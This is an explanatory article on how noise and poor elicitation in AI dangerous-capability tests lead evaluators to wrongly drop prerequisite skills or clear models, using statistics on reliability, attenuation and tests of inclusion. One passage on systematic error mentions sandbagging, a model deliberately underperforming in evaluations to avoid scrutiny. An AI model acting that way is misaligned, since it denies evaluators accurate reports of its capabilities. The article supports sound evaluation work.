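# Unreliable capability tests and false conclusions about what an AI model needs or lacks

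## What is a prerequisite, and what makes a test of it unreliable?

AI developers and government institutes test new language models before release for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a pathogen. They often cannot test the danger itself, so they test the skills it seems to depend on. Luck affects the results of any such test, and an evaluator who overlooks it can wrongly conclude that a skill is irrelevant to an attack that requires it, or that a model lacks a skill it has.

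In an invented case, an evaluator worries that language models may soon carry out a complete attack on a company's network without human help. She suspects that an attack can succeed only if the attacker, once inside, can move from one machine to the next, so she adds that skill to her list of things to watch. Twenty recent models, all fairly strong, each attempt ten short tasks that test the skill and then a long simulated attack. Models that do well on the short tasks do only slightly better than the others in the simulated attack. She concludes that the attack does not depend on the skill and removes the skill from her list.

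She could be right, but with only ten tasks, she could have seen the same scores by chance even if the attack were impossible without the skill.

### Target capabilities and prerequisites

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as a task or function that a system can perform "in specific conditions", and how competently it can do so. A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do. Evaluators mostly test dangerous capabilities by proxy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dangerous capability evaluation as measuring performance on substitute tasks, which should give strong evidence of how close a model is to a threshold beyond which severe harm becomes possible. For example, an evaluator cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, but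 can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

The target capability is the ability we ultimately care about, here carrying out a complete cyberattack. A prerequisite is a skill without which the target capability is impossible, though the skill may not be enough on its own. For example, a model may move between machines easily and still fail at the attack because it never finds a way into the network. This doesn't rule out the skill as a prerequisite, but a model that could carry out the attack without the skill would.

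Evaluators usually identify candidate skills by working backwards from a threat. In the running example in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), an official must decide whether to allow an AI system onto the market, and fears that software developers without security training who work at critical infrastructure could use it to attack their employer. Gekker and colleagues choose moving through the network while keeping the ability to run malicious code as the critical skill. They leave out gathering information about the target from outside because an insider already knows the place, though an outsider might well need it. Whether a skill is a prerequisite therefore depends on the route to harm that the evaluator has in mind, and Gekker and colleagues note that a threat may have several routes. Their category of critical capabilities is also wider than that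 of prerequisites, because it includes the hardest parts of the work and whatever lets an attacker operate at scale, and an attacker with more time or money may be able to do without those skills.

### Scores, luck and reliability

The standard theory of test scores starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines the true score as the average a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of a test, and measurement error as the random difference between the observed score and that average. If a model passes 86 per cent of a test's tasks in the long run but only seven out of ten today, its observed score is 70, its true score is 86 and the error is −16.

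The rest of the argument depends on how widely these quantities spread, which is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose half of the evaluator's twenty models have a true score of 74 on the skill test and half have 86. Each score is 6 points from the mean of 80, so the variance of the true scores is 36, and the standard deviation, its square root, is 6 points. Errors also have a variance. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of passing each task, its scores on separate sets of ten tasks scatter around 80 with a standard deviation of between 12 and 13 points. Using 12 for simplicity, the error variance is 144.

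A correlation expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no straight-line relation and 1 for a perfect rising one. Say that the evaluator finds 0.3 between the skill test and the simulated attack. Squaring a correlation gives the explained variance, the share of the variance in one measure that the other predicts, and the square of 0.3 is 0.09. On paper the skill accounts for 9 per cent of the differences in attack performance, which looks like a poor reason to keep watching it. (Twenty models are also very few. A conventional 95 per cent confidence interval around this 0.3 runs from about −0.16 to 0.66, and that range reflects only the small number of models.)

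How much weight can those scores bear? Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = true-score variance ÷ (true-score variance + error variance)

For the twenty models, the reliability is 36 ÷ (36 + 144), or 0.2, so four fifths of the variance in their skill test scores comes from luck. If the evaluator picked one model from the weaker half and one from the stronger half, the weaker one would score higher roughly one time in four, assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Such a test cannot correlate strongly with anything. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* notes that a test's correlations with other measures fall with the square root of its reliability, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

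In AI safety, "reliability" also means a system's tendency to do its job consistently. A model can be completely reliable in this sense even when the scores from a test that includes it are mostly noise.

A test's statistical reliability depends on which models take it. Suppose the same ten tasks go to a mixed group, half old models with a true score of 26 and half newer ones with 74. The variance of the true scores is now 576, and with the error variance still at 144, the reliability is 0.8. This is an approximation, because luck affects the scores of middling models somewhat more than those of strong ones. An exact calculation for ten tasks gives 0.75 for the mixed group and 0.19 for the strong one. The same tasks separate weak models from strong ones very well but hardly distinguish strong models from each other.

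Psychologists know this effect from testing people. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, notes that a test can be less reliable among university students than among people of the same age at all levels of education, because the students resemble each other more. In his example, a reaction-time measure has a noise variance of 30. By the formula above, its reliability is 0.14 if people's true times have a variance of 5, and 0.87 if they have a variance of 200. When *Clarifying the reliability paradox* varies the two parts separately in simulated data, more error lowers reliability and larger differences between subjects raise it.

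An evaluator who reads that a benchmark has a reliability of 0.8 therefore needs to know which models that figure was measured on. If they span several years of progress, the figure is a poor guide to how reliable the benchmark is for this year's leading models, which are the ones people have to make decisions about. The typical size of the error in points applies better from one group of models to another. Lee and Harris call it the standard error of measurement and describe it as relatively insensitive to the group that takes the test, though it varies with the level of the score.

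A test can give a clear result for a group and still measure individuals unreliably. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and they slow down when the word names a different colour. Researchers can demonstrate the slowing in small samples, but an individual's score often changes a good deal between sessions. Krajcsi explains that small differences between individuals make an average effect easier to detect but individuals harder to rank. Similarly, twenty models might all score far above chance on a skill test. That would show that models of this generation have some of the skill, but the scores could still be useless for working out whether the models with more of it are better attackers.

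### Random error and systematic error

The errors discussed so far are due to luck and average out, but others do not. For AI models, the most important of these comes from elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. Models that fail with a bare prompt and no tools often succeed with better support. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about a test configuration. Small losses also compound. In the paper's illustration, nine shortcomings that each reduce a model's performance by 10 per cent together leave 39 per cent of it, assuming they act independently, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification.

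*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives an example with harmless questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-option questions, the small model Llama-3.2-3B leads Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt has no worked examples. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama trails by 16.6 points. Its drop disappears when the same two examples are given as earlier turns of a chat. A tester who had tried only the first two-example format would have found a large, repeatable weakness that came from the layout of the prompt.

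Systematic error can also raise scores, as when the test questions were in the model's training data. The model itself may cause systematic error by sandbagging, which means performing below its capabilities in an evaluation, possibly to avoid further scrutiny. Underestimating capabilities is the main concern when judging what a model lacks.

Random and systematic error affect test statistics differently. Suppose a clumsy prompt lowers all twenty models' scores on the skill test by 20 points. The mean falls from 80 to 60, but the differences between the models stay the same, and so do the variance, the reliability and the correlation with the attack. (This holds only until scores reach the bottom of the scale, because the test can't distinguish between models that all score zero.) If the prompt lowers some models' scores more than others, reliability may even rise. The loss recurs at every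 repetition, so it counts as part of the true score, and Lee and Harris observe that variation in bias adds to true-score variance. High reliability is therefore not evidence of good elicitation, since the true score is an average under stated conditions and can be far below what the model could achieve under better ones.

Averaging over repetitions of the test divides the error variance by the number of repetitions, so sixteen sets of ten tasks would reduce it from 144 to 9 and raise the reliability among the twenty strong models from 0.2 to 0.8. But no number of repetitions would recover the 20 points lost to the prompt; only better elicitation would. Li and Ni similarly point out that when a prompt's wording shifts the score on every item, neither averaging over more items nor any correction that uses the reliability removes the shift.

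Whether an error appears as random noise or a fixed bias depends partly on what the evaluator changes between runs. In Li and Ni's language-model tests, scoring was deterministic, so the same prompt always produced the same answers and rerunning it would have revealed no error. They varied the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options, and treated the differences in results as noise. If an evaluator uses only one wording, its effect on the results becomes a fixed bias of unknown size.

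### Two inferences from a skill test

The evaluator with the twenty models compared them to find out whether the attack requires the skill. If it does, she has falsely rejected a prerequisite. Random error makes this mistake more likely because it shrinks the correlation she relied on. A uniform loss of 20 points would not have misled her, since it leaves the correlation unchanged.

Suppose a colleague has a single model to assess. He accepts that the attack requires the skill, and he counts a model as having the skill if it passes at least eight tasks out of ten. This one passes six, so he infers that it lacks the skill and therefore cannot carry out the attack. The second inference is valid, because a model that lacks a required skill also lacks the target capability. The first is weaker, because a model can have the skill and still score low. If this model does have the skill, he has made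 a false finding of absence.

Both kinds of error can lead him there. A model with a true score of 86 falls short of eight passes about 15 per cent of the time by chance, and a few more sets of tasks would probably reveal the mistake. If a poor prompt lowers the model's score by 20 points, it falls short about 72 per cent of the time. More testing then makes him more confident in the wrong answer, because the average settles near 66.

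No model can acquire the target capability before it has a real prerequisite skill, so the skill's appearance gives developers the early warning they need to prepare safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous threshold. A real prerequisite also lets evaluators rule out danger for as long as a model lacks the skill. An evaluator who wrongly rejects the prerequisite loses both benefits. She may fail to notice that a model is becoming dangerous, and she may also restrict a harmless one because she has given up the argument that would have cleared it. An evaluator who wrongly concludes that a model lacks the skill gains a false reason for reassurance. Gekker and colleagues note that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious risks, while one that is too strict holds back useful models and erodes trust in later warnings.

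The colleague's argument depends on the belief that the skill is a prerequisite. If the first evaluator corrects her mistake by putting the skill back on the list, she regains her early warning and a sound way of clearing models that lack the skill. But she will sometimes clear a model that has the skill unless she also improves the ten tasks and how she prompts the models.

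## How does noise in a test shrink the link between two abilities?

The evaluator who took the skill off her list had compared two sets of scores, and luck had affected both. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much luck of this kind weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test X × reliability of test Y)

The true correlation is the correlation between true scores. The observed correlation is what an evaluator would find on average, although any single sample will give a somewhat higher or lower value. Real tests always have a reliability below 1, so noise makes the observed correlation closer to zero than the true one.

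### Where the formula comes from

The correlation between tests X and Y is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the average, over all models, of each model's difference from the mean on X multiplied by its difference from the mean on Y. It is positive if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. Dividing by the standard deviations keeps the correlation between −1 and 1.

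Each observed score is a true score plus an error, so multiplying a model's scores on two tests gives four products: the two true scores, each test's true score with the other test's error, and the two errors. If the errors are pure luck, every product that contains an error averages zero in the long run, because a model that gets lucky on one test is no more likely than any other to have high ability or good luck on the other. Only the product of the true scores remains, so noise leaves the covariance unchanged.

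Noise does increase the variances, because errors spread the scores out and that spread doesn't cancel. Reliability is the true-score variance divided by the total variance, so the total variance is the true-score variance divided by the reliability. This makes the denominator of the correlation larger, and dividing the same covariance by it gives Spearman's formula.

Suppose the evaluator adds seven tasks to her skill test. The true-score variance among her twenty models stays at 36 and the error variance falls from 144 to about 84, which raises the reliability from 0.2 to 0.3. She scores the simulated attack by the percentage of steps a model completes. Those scores have a true-score variance of 84 and an error variance of 36, so their reliability is 0.7. If the true correlation is 0.6, the covariance is 33.

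| | True scores | Observed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 33 | 33 |
| Variance, skill test | 36 | 120 |
| Variance, simulated attack | 84 | 120 |
| Product of standard deviations | 55 | 120 |
| Correlation | 0.6 | 0.275 |
| Explained variance | 36% | 7.6% |

On paper the skill accounts for less than 8 per cent of the differences in attack performance, when the true figure is 36 per cent. Her original ten-task test was worse still. With reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, even a perfect correlation between true scores would appear on average as 0.37. (Spearman proposed dividing the shrinkage back out, though simulations in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* show that the corrected values can be unstable.)

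### When the formula holds

Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) derive the same result for biological data in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*. They assume that errors add to the true values, average zero, and are independent of the true values and of each other. They also assume bell-shaped distributions, but the algebra above doesn't need them. The size of the errors can also differ between models, since the formula still works with the average error variance.

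Shared errors are a more serious problem. Saccenti and colleagues point out that a mistake in preparing a laboratory sample can shift every substance measured in it. Similarly, if an AI evaluator runs both tests on the same afternoon, a server fault might cut some models' answers short on both. Those models would then score too low on both tests, which adds to the covariance. If the fault added 20 to the covariance in the example, the observed correlation would be 53 ÷ 120, or 0.44. Errors can also run in opposite directions on the two tests, which lowers the correlation more than the formula predicts. The formula is reliable only if the errors on the two tests are independent.

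Testing more models does not reduce the shrinkage. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that more observations cannot narrow the gap between the observed and true correlations, and Spearman (1910) made the same point about longer series of measurements. With a thousand models, the evaluator would get a precise estimate of the shrunken correlation, 0.275. The shrinkage also appears in real data when researchers lower the reliability on purpose. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* describes drawing smaller and smaller portions of people's results on pairs of tasks, a thousand times at each level of reliability, and finding that the average correlation fell below the true one when reliability was low.

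### A strong link that noise had hidden

Biologists have made much the same mistake as the evaluator. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA) and then builds the protein from the copy. In a wide range of organisms, measured mRNA levels explained only 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in protein levels. Many researchers attributed the rest to later steps and looked for mechanisms to explain it.

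*Accounting for Experimental Noise* (Csárdi, Franks and colleagues, 2015) re-examined 24 studies of budding yeast grown under similar conditions. mRNA measurements from two different studies typically correlated at only 0.62, and protein measurements at 0.57. These figures estimate reliability, so even if mRNA levels predicted protein levels perfectly, a researcher comparing one study of each should expect a correlation of about 0.6. The median correlation between mRNA and protein measurements was 0.54.

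Csárdi and colleagues then took 549 genes for which they had at least eight measurements of each kind. As they averaged more of these measurements, the explained variance rose from 33 to 72 per cent. The genes were the same throughout, so the rise can't be due to a switch to genes with a stronger link. Their final estimate for the whole genome is higher, at more than 85 per cent, but it is less direct evidence than the averaging because it relies on a statistical model that also has to account for missing data.

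Repeated measurements within a single study agreed much more closely, with median correlations of 0.97 for mRNA and 0.93 for protein. These correlations were so high partly because the same biases affected every measurement in a study, which only a comparison with other studies could reveal. A researcher who used them as the reliabilities would have concluded that noise hardly mattered. An AI evaluator who reruns a test with the same prompt and tools risks overestimating the test's reliability in the same way.

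### Why "not significant" says little

With only twenty models, unrelated abilities can easily show a sizeable correlation by chance, so researchers usually test whether the correlation is statistically significant. In a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a correlation is significant if unrelated abilities would produce one at least as far from zero less than 5 per cent of the time. The test's power is its probability of detecting a link of a given size.

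A standard approximation, which *Clarifying the reliability paradox* also uses, gives the number of models needed for 80 per cent power:

number of models ≈ 3 + (2.8 ÷ artanh r)²

Here r is the correlation the evaluator can expect to observe, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. With perfect tests, r would be 0.6 and 20 models would be enough, but at 0.275 she needs about 100. With only 20 models, the power is roughly 21 per cent, so she will miss the link about four times out of five.

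The number of participants needed to detect a correlation grows roughly in inverse proportion to the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) give an example in *The reliability paradox*, where the true correlation is 0.5 and each measure has a reliability of 0.6, a level psychologists commonly call good. A researcher needs 84 participants to detect that correlation, but would calculate only 29 if they ignored the noise.

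A non-significant result from such a weak test is hardly evidence against a link. Suppose the evaluator initially thought the true correlation was equally likely to be 0.6 or zero. She would get a non-significant result about 79 per cent of the time if it were 0.6, and 95 per cent of the time if it were zero. That result should therefore lower her probability of a link only from 50 to about 45 per cent. With perfect tests, it would have lowered it to about 17 per cent.

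Noise can also make published correlations too high. With twenty models, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, so every significant positive result in the example would be higher than the expected 0.275. Hedge and colleagues warn that if journals favour significant findings, the average published correlation can be an overestimate, even though noise lowers correlations on average. An evaluator reading the literature on a skill may find a few strong correlations and a larger number of studies that appear to find no link, even though the same moderate link underlies them all.

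Noise can also hide a real link when researchers use a fixed cut-off instead of a significance test. Researchers who study metabolism often treat two substances as connected only if their correlation exceeds 0.6. In a simulation by Saccenti and colleagues, an error variance of about 15 per cent of the biological variance was enough to lower the correlation between two connected substances below that cut-off.

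### More tasks instead of more models

An evaluator can rarely find eighty more models of the current generation, but she can usually write more tasks. Spearman and another psychologist, William Brown, independently published a formula in 1910 for the effect of lengthening a test:

new reliability = k × R ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R)

R is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. The formula follows because averaging k comparable sets of tasks divides the error variance by k.

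If she lengthens her skill test from 17 tasks to 68, its reliability rises from 0.3 to 0.63. She can then expect a correlation of about 0.40, and needs 47 models to detect it instead of about 100. Further gains come more slowly, and a reliability of 0.9 would take roughly 360 tasks, 21 times the original length. Even with a perfect skill test, she would expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 rather than the true 0.6, because the simulated attack is also noisy. Repeating the attack would reduce that noise, but a long simulation takes far more resources to repeat than a short task.

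The formula assumes that the new tasks are as good as the old ones and that their errors are independent. Adding fifty near-copies of one task would help much less, because a model that fails one for some accidental reason will probably fail the others.

### What noise does to a slope

Instead of calculating a correlation, the evaluator might fit a straight line that predicts attack scores from skill scores. The slope of that line is the covariance divided by the variance of the skill scores. For true scores, the slope is 33 ÷ 36, or 0.92, so models with ten more points of skill complete about nine percentage points more of the attack. For observed scores, it is 33 ÷ 120, or 0.275, so the same ten-point difference in skill predicts an increase of less than three percentage points.

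Statisticians call this regression dilution. Error in the predictor shrinks the slope by the predictor's full reliability, 0.3 in this case, and not by its square root. Error in the outcome has no such effect, because it changes neither the covariance nor the variance of the predictor. It scatters the points more widely around the line, which makes the slope less certain but leaves it correct on average. (With several predictors, noise in one can distort the slopes of the others too.)

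The choice of predictor therefore matters. If the evaluator predicted skill scores from attack scores instead, the slope would shrink only to 0.7 times its true value, because she measures the attack more reliably. A diluted slope can mislead. In yeast, ordinary regression on logarithmic scales had given a slope of 1.08, which suggested that protein levels are roughly proportional to mRNA levels. When Csárdi and colleagues allowed for noise, they found that protein levels rose much more steeply with mRNA levels.

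The diluted slope of 0.275 is still useful for predicting how the next model will do in the attack from its score on the same seventeen tasks. If that model resembles the others, its score will contain the same kind of luck, so the prediction will be correct on average. But the slope badly understates how much further models that are truly better at the skill get in the attack, and the evaluator needs to know that to decide whether to monitor the skill.

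### The reliability paradox

The Stroop task produces a clear average effect but unstable individual scores, a pattern psychologists call the reliability paradox. Hedge and colleagues looked for the same pattern in seven well-known tasks, including the Stroop. In three studies, 50, 62 and 42 students took the tasks in two 90-minute sessions about three weeks apart, completing several hundred trials of each task per session (720 for the Stroop). The expected effects appeared, as they nearly always do with these tasks. Hedge and colleagues then calculated how consistently each task ranked individuals across the two sessions. Where the table gives two figures, they come from the first and second studies.

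| Task | What the score measures | Test–retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go | Pressing a key when one should hold back | 0.76, 0.76 |
| Posner cueing | Time gained from a correct hint about where a target will appear | 0.70 |
| Stroop | Slowing when a word names a different colour from its ink | 0.60, 0.66 |
| Flanker | Slowing when surrounding arrows point the other way | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Stop-signal | Time needed to cancel a response | 0.36, 0.49 |
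| SNARC | Faster responses to small numbers with the left hand and large ones with the right | 0.22 |
| Navon | Faster responses to a large letter than to the small letters that form it | 0 |

In the Navon task, the advantage for the large letter was highly robust and similar in size in each session, but a student's advantage in one session did not predict how it would compare with other students' in the next. The individual figures are imprecise because each comes from 40 to 57 people. For example, the 95 per cent interval for the Stroop task in the first study runs from 0.31 to 0.78.

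The low figures partly reflect how little people differ on these scores. In the first flanker study, the slowing score had a reliability of only 0.40, while the two reaction times used to calculate it had 0.74 and 0.66. Yet the slowing score had the smallest typical error, at 15 milliseconds compared with 24 and 32. Subtracting one time from the other removes most of the differences between fast and slow people, and what remains is small compared with the error. Psychologists have kept using tasks on which people respond alike because those tasks produce dependable average effects.

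For most tasks, reliability was similarly low when Hedge and colleagues compared parts of the same session, so real changes in the students over three weeks probably don't explain the problem. The students did differ consistently in other ways, since a questionnaire about impulsiveness, given in the same sessions, had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91. More elaborate statistics have not removed the problem. *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* reanalyses these data together with another set, using a model of how people reach each decision. Its estimates of how well the conflict effects hold up from one session to the next range only from 0.13 to 0.48.

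Tests that rank people unreliably can hide a mechanism that two abilities share. Hedge and colleagues found no correlation between people's Stroop slowing and the time they needed to cancel a response. But other researchers had already combined the tasks and found that people took longer to cancel their response to a conflicting colour word than to a neutral word. Changing the conditions for the same people thus revealed an overlap that comparing different people had missed. The AI evaluator could likewise conclude from her weak correlation that the skill and the attack are unrelated, when all twenty models may be using the skill in the attack.

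### Where later work qualifies the paradox

Krajcsi argues that the paradox isn't strictly a paradox. The power to detect an average effect depends on the sum of the true-score variance and the error variance, while reliability depends on their ratio. The sum doesn't determine the ratio, so a robust task may be reliable or unreliable. He considers it an open question whether robust tasks are *usually* unreliable. The studies that report the problem have mostly chosen tasks scored by subtracting one condition from another, and such scores tend to be less reliable than the measurements that go into them. His point fits the table, where the most reliable score, go/no-go, involves no subtraction. Hedge and colleagues have shown that a dependable average effect can come with an unreliable ranking, but not how often this happens across psychology, let alone in tests of AI models.

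*Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows that noise in a test weakens comparisons between groups, although several researchers had written that low reliability matters only for ranking individuals. If something other than the test defines the groups, the observed difference between them, measured in standard deviations, equals the true difference times the square root of the reliability.

Suppose the evaluator compares open-weight models with closed ones, and their true averages on the seventeen-task skill test differ by 6 points. If the true scores have a variance of 36 within each group, that difference is one standard deviation. Noise doesn't change the 6-point difference on average, but it raises the variance within each group to 120, so the observed difference is only 0.55 standard deviations. For 80 per cent power, she needs about 105 models in all, compared with 32 if the test were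 perfect.

This is compatible with Krajcsi's claim that reliability has no direct effect on comparisons of averages, because the two papers hold different things constant. Suppose the models within each group were more alike, with a true-score variance of 6 instead of 36, while the gap of 6 points and the error variance of 84 stayed the same. Reliability would fall from 0.3 to 0.07, but the evaluator would need only 79 models instead of 105, because the total variance would be smaller. So reliability alone doesn't determine power, as Krajcsi says, but extra noise always reduces it, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* says. That paper adds that when researchers form the groups by splitting a continuous score, making individuals more similar also shrinks the gap between the groups, so the advantage in this example disappears.

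The evaluator should be careful about dividing her models into those that got more than halfway through the attack and those that didn't, then comparing the groups' skill scores. Luck would put some models in the wrong group, and the split would discard the difference between a model that barely started and one that nearly reached halfway. In the paper's simulations, splitting scores this way substantially increased the sample needed to detect the same link, most of all when reliability was low.

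## Should a prerequisite be judged by the variance it explains?

With better tests, the evaluator could estimate the true correlation between the skill and the attack more accurately, but that correlation can be low even when the attack is impossible without the skill. It depends on how many models have the skill and on how much else the attack requires, and she can't infer from either whether an attacker could succeed without the skill.

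### A strict prerequisite can explain 4 per cent

Suppose each model either has the skill or lacks it, and either can or cannot carry out the attack, and perfect tests record both. A share p of the models has the skill, and a share q of those can also carry out the attack. No model without the skill can, so a share pq of all models can carry out the attack.

Give each model 1 for an ability it has and 0 for one it lacks. The variance of such a score is the share of ones times the share of zeros, which is p(1 − p) for the skill and pq(1 − pq) for the attack. The covariance is the share of models with both abilities minus the product of the two separate shares. That is pq − p × pq, or pq(1 − p). Explained variance is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

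explained variance = [pq(1 − p)]² ÷ [p(1 − p) × pq(1 − pq)] = q(1 − p) ÷ (1 − pq)

If 90 per cent of models have the skill and 30 per cent of those can carry out the attack, the skill explains 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 4 per cent, of the variance in whether models can carry it out. The correlation is 0.2, so even with perfect tests the evaluator would need roughly 190 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Noise in the tests would shrink the correlation further.

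The table keeps q at 0.3 and changes only how common the skill is.

| Models with the skill | Models that can carry out the attack | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 28% |
| 50% | 15% | 18% |
| 90% | 27% | 4% |
| 99% | 30% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 30% | Cannot be calculated |

The attack requires the skill equally in every row. When nearly all models have the skill, hardly any are left to compare them with, and when all models have it, the skill score has no variance. Similarly, knowing how the pieces move explains none of the differences in strength between members of a chess club.

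Under the formula, a skill's explained variance also can't exceed q, the share of those with the skill who have the target capability, however rare the skill is. A prerequisite explains all the variance only if it is also sufficient. A complicated target such as a full cyberattack takes many skills at once, so q will be small for each skill, and each will look unimportant.

A skill that attackers don't need may even look more important than one they do. Suppose half the models write tidy scripts, and 45 per cent of those models can carry out the attack, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. Writing tidy scripts then explains about 16 per cent of the variance, four times as much as the strict prerequisite in the 90 per cent row. An evaluator who ranked skills by explained variance would wrongly keep tidy scripting over the prerequisite.

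A low figure is still useful to her. If 90 per cent of models have the skill, testing for it will clear few of them, and she may reasonably spend her time on a rarer skill. But she would be wrong to conclude that the attack doesn't depend on the common one.

### Looking for exceptions

Models that have the skill but can't carry out the attack lower the explained variance, but they aren't evidence that the skill is unnecessary. The evaluator should look instead for models that can carry out the attack without the skill. If the tests were perfect, one such model would be enough to show that the skill isn't a prerequisite.

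Real tests are noisy, so an evaluator is likely to find apparent counterexamples to a prerequisite even when no real ones exist. Suppose that twenty models can carry out the attack and all of them have the skill. Each has a true score of 86 per cent on the ten-task skill test, so it misses the pass mark of eight about 15 per cent of the time. The evaluator should expect about three models to complete the attack but fail the skill test, and she has a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If she treats any exception as a refutation, she will reject a real prerequisite almost every time.

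Luck can also produce false exceptions when a model that has neither ability happens to pass the test of the target capability. It can hide a real exception when a model without the skill passes the skill test by guessing. Poor elicitation is worse, because with the clumsy prompt that lowers each model's score by 20 points, about fourteen of the twenty models would fail the skill test.

So the number of exceptions means little until the evaluator knows how many to expect from errors alone.

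### The test of inclusion

Educational researchers worked out how to calculate that number for school pupils. In *A test of inclusion which allows for errors of measurement*, White and Clark (1973) derived a test of the hypothesis that everyone who has a higher skill also has the lower skill, its supposed prerequisite. Test-takers fall into four classes: those with both skills, neither, only the lower, or only the higher. The hypothesis is that the last class is empty.

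Nobody can observe the classes directly, so each test-taker answers two questions on each skill. Four probabilities describe the errors:

- a is the chance that someone with the lower skill answers a lower-skill question correctly
- g is the chance that someone without it does
- c is the chance that someone with the higher skill answers a higher-skill question correctly
- d is the chance that someone without it does

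The most suspicious result is failing both lower-skill questions and passing both higher-skill ones. If luck on one question is independent of luck on the others, each class produces this result at a different rate.

| Class | Share of test-takers | Chance of failing both lower-skill questions | Chance of passing both higher-skill questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | N | (1 − g)² | d² |
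| Lower skill only | L | (1 − a)² | d² |
| Higher skill only | H | (1 − g)² | c² |
| Both skills | B | (1 − a)² | c² |

Multiplying across each row and adding the rows gives the overall probability of the suspicious result:

N(1 − g)²d² + L(1 − a)²d² + H(1 − g)²c² + B(1 − a)²c²

If the lower skill is a prerequisite, H is zero and the third term disappears. The other three terms give the rate of false counterexamples. The tester rejects the prerequisite only if there are clearly more suspicious results than these terms predict.

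Suppose that the evaluator tests 40 models. Twenty have both skills, ten have only the lower one and ten have neither. A model with the lower skill has a 70 per cent chance of answering each of the two questions on it correctly, a model with the higher skill always passes both of its questions, and no model guesses correctly. A false counterexample is then always a model that has both skills but misses both questions on the lower one. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.3², or 0.045, per model. Among 40 models, she should expect 1.8 false counterexamples, and the chance of at least one is about 85 per cent. The chance of five or more is only about 3 per cent, so it would be sensible to start doubting the prerequisite at five.

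### Why one question per skill cannot work

The evaluator needs to know the 70 per cent to make this calculation. She can work it out because models with the skill sometimes pass one of its questions and fail the other. Thirty of her 40 models have the lower skill, so on average 14.7 pass both lower-skill questions and 12.6 pass exactly one. If no model guesses, the chance that a model with the skill passes a question is (2 × 14.7) ÷ (2 × 14.7 + 12.6), or 29.4 ÷ 42, which is 0.7.

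With a single question per skill, she would never see a model contradict itself. On average, her results would look like this:

| | Passes the higher-skill question | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the lower-skill question | 14 | 7 |
| Fails it | 6 | 13 |

Six models pass the higher-skill question and fail the lower-skill one, all because of bad luck. But the four numbers would be the same if the questions were perfect and the six models were real exceptions. No statistical method can distinguish these two cases, even with a thousand models.

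Two questions on a skill give two independent figures, the share of models that pass both and the share that pass exactly one. These are enough to work out two unknowns, the share of models with the skill and the chance that such a model passes a question. If models without the skill can guess correctly, their chance of doing so is a third unknown, and a third question supplies the extra figure. White and Clark give formulae for three questions per skill and for one case with two. Guessing matters for language models because many of their tests are multiple choice. With four options, a model that lacks the lower skill and guesses at random fails both questions only 56 per cent of the time, so guessing would hide nearly half the real exceptions.

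### How much the test can detect

Forty models is a small sample for this test. If four of the twenty models with the higher skill really lacked the lower one, the evaluator would reach her limit of five suspicious results about 78 per cent of the time. If only one did, she would reach it about 8 per cent of the time, even though one real exception is enough to refute a strict prerequisite. Her estimate of the error rate is also rough, because with 40 models the chance of passing a question could plausibly be between 0.54 and 0.86, and the expected number of false counterexamples between about 0.4 and 4. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to the “Test of Inclusion”* (Owston, 1979) accounts for this uncertainty by estimating the share of people who have only the higher skill and the variance of that estimate.

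AI evaluators have an advantage over teachers here, because a model doesn't get tired or learn from the test. An evaluator can give each model with a suspicious result eight new questions on the lower skill. A model with the skill would fail all eight less than once in ten thousand times, so a few minutes of extra testing could help more than doubling the number of models.

More questions help only if the errors are independent. If a poor prompt lowers every model's chance on every question by the same amount, the test still works, because the lower chance shows up as more disagreement between the two questions, which the calculation allows for. But suppose three of the twenty models with both skills can't follow the answer format of the skill test and so fail every question in it. Their results on the two questions then agree, so these models appear to lack the skill, and the evaluator would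 reach five suspicious results nearly half the time with no real exceptions. Before she believes a counterexample, she should try to elicit the skill from that model with a different prompt and better tools.

The test also requires models that have the target capability. If perfect tests found no exception among twenty capable models, exceptions could still make up as many as 14 per cent of all such models, at 95 per cent confidence. This assumes that the twenty are a random sample, but real models share training data and methods, and the next one may work differently. If no model can yet carry out a complete attack, an evaluator who wants early warning can only run the test on an easier version of the target and argue that the harder version depends on the same skill.

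### Learning hierarchies and latent classes

White and Clark were trying to answer a question about teaching. In the early 1960s the American psychologist Robert Gagné proposed that teachers could break a task down by repeatedly asking what a pupil must be able to do first. This produces a learning hierarchy, in which each skill depends on the ones below it. A hierarchy drawn up without testing pupils may be wrong, so researchers looked for ways to check it against pupils' answers.

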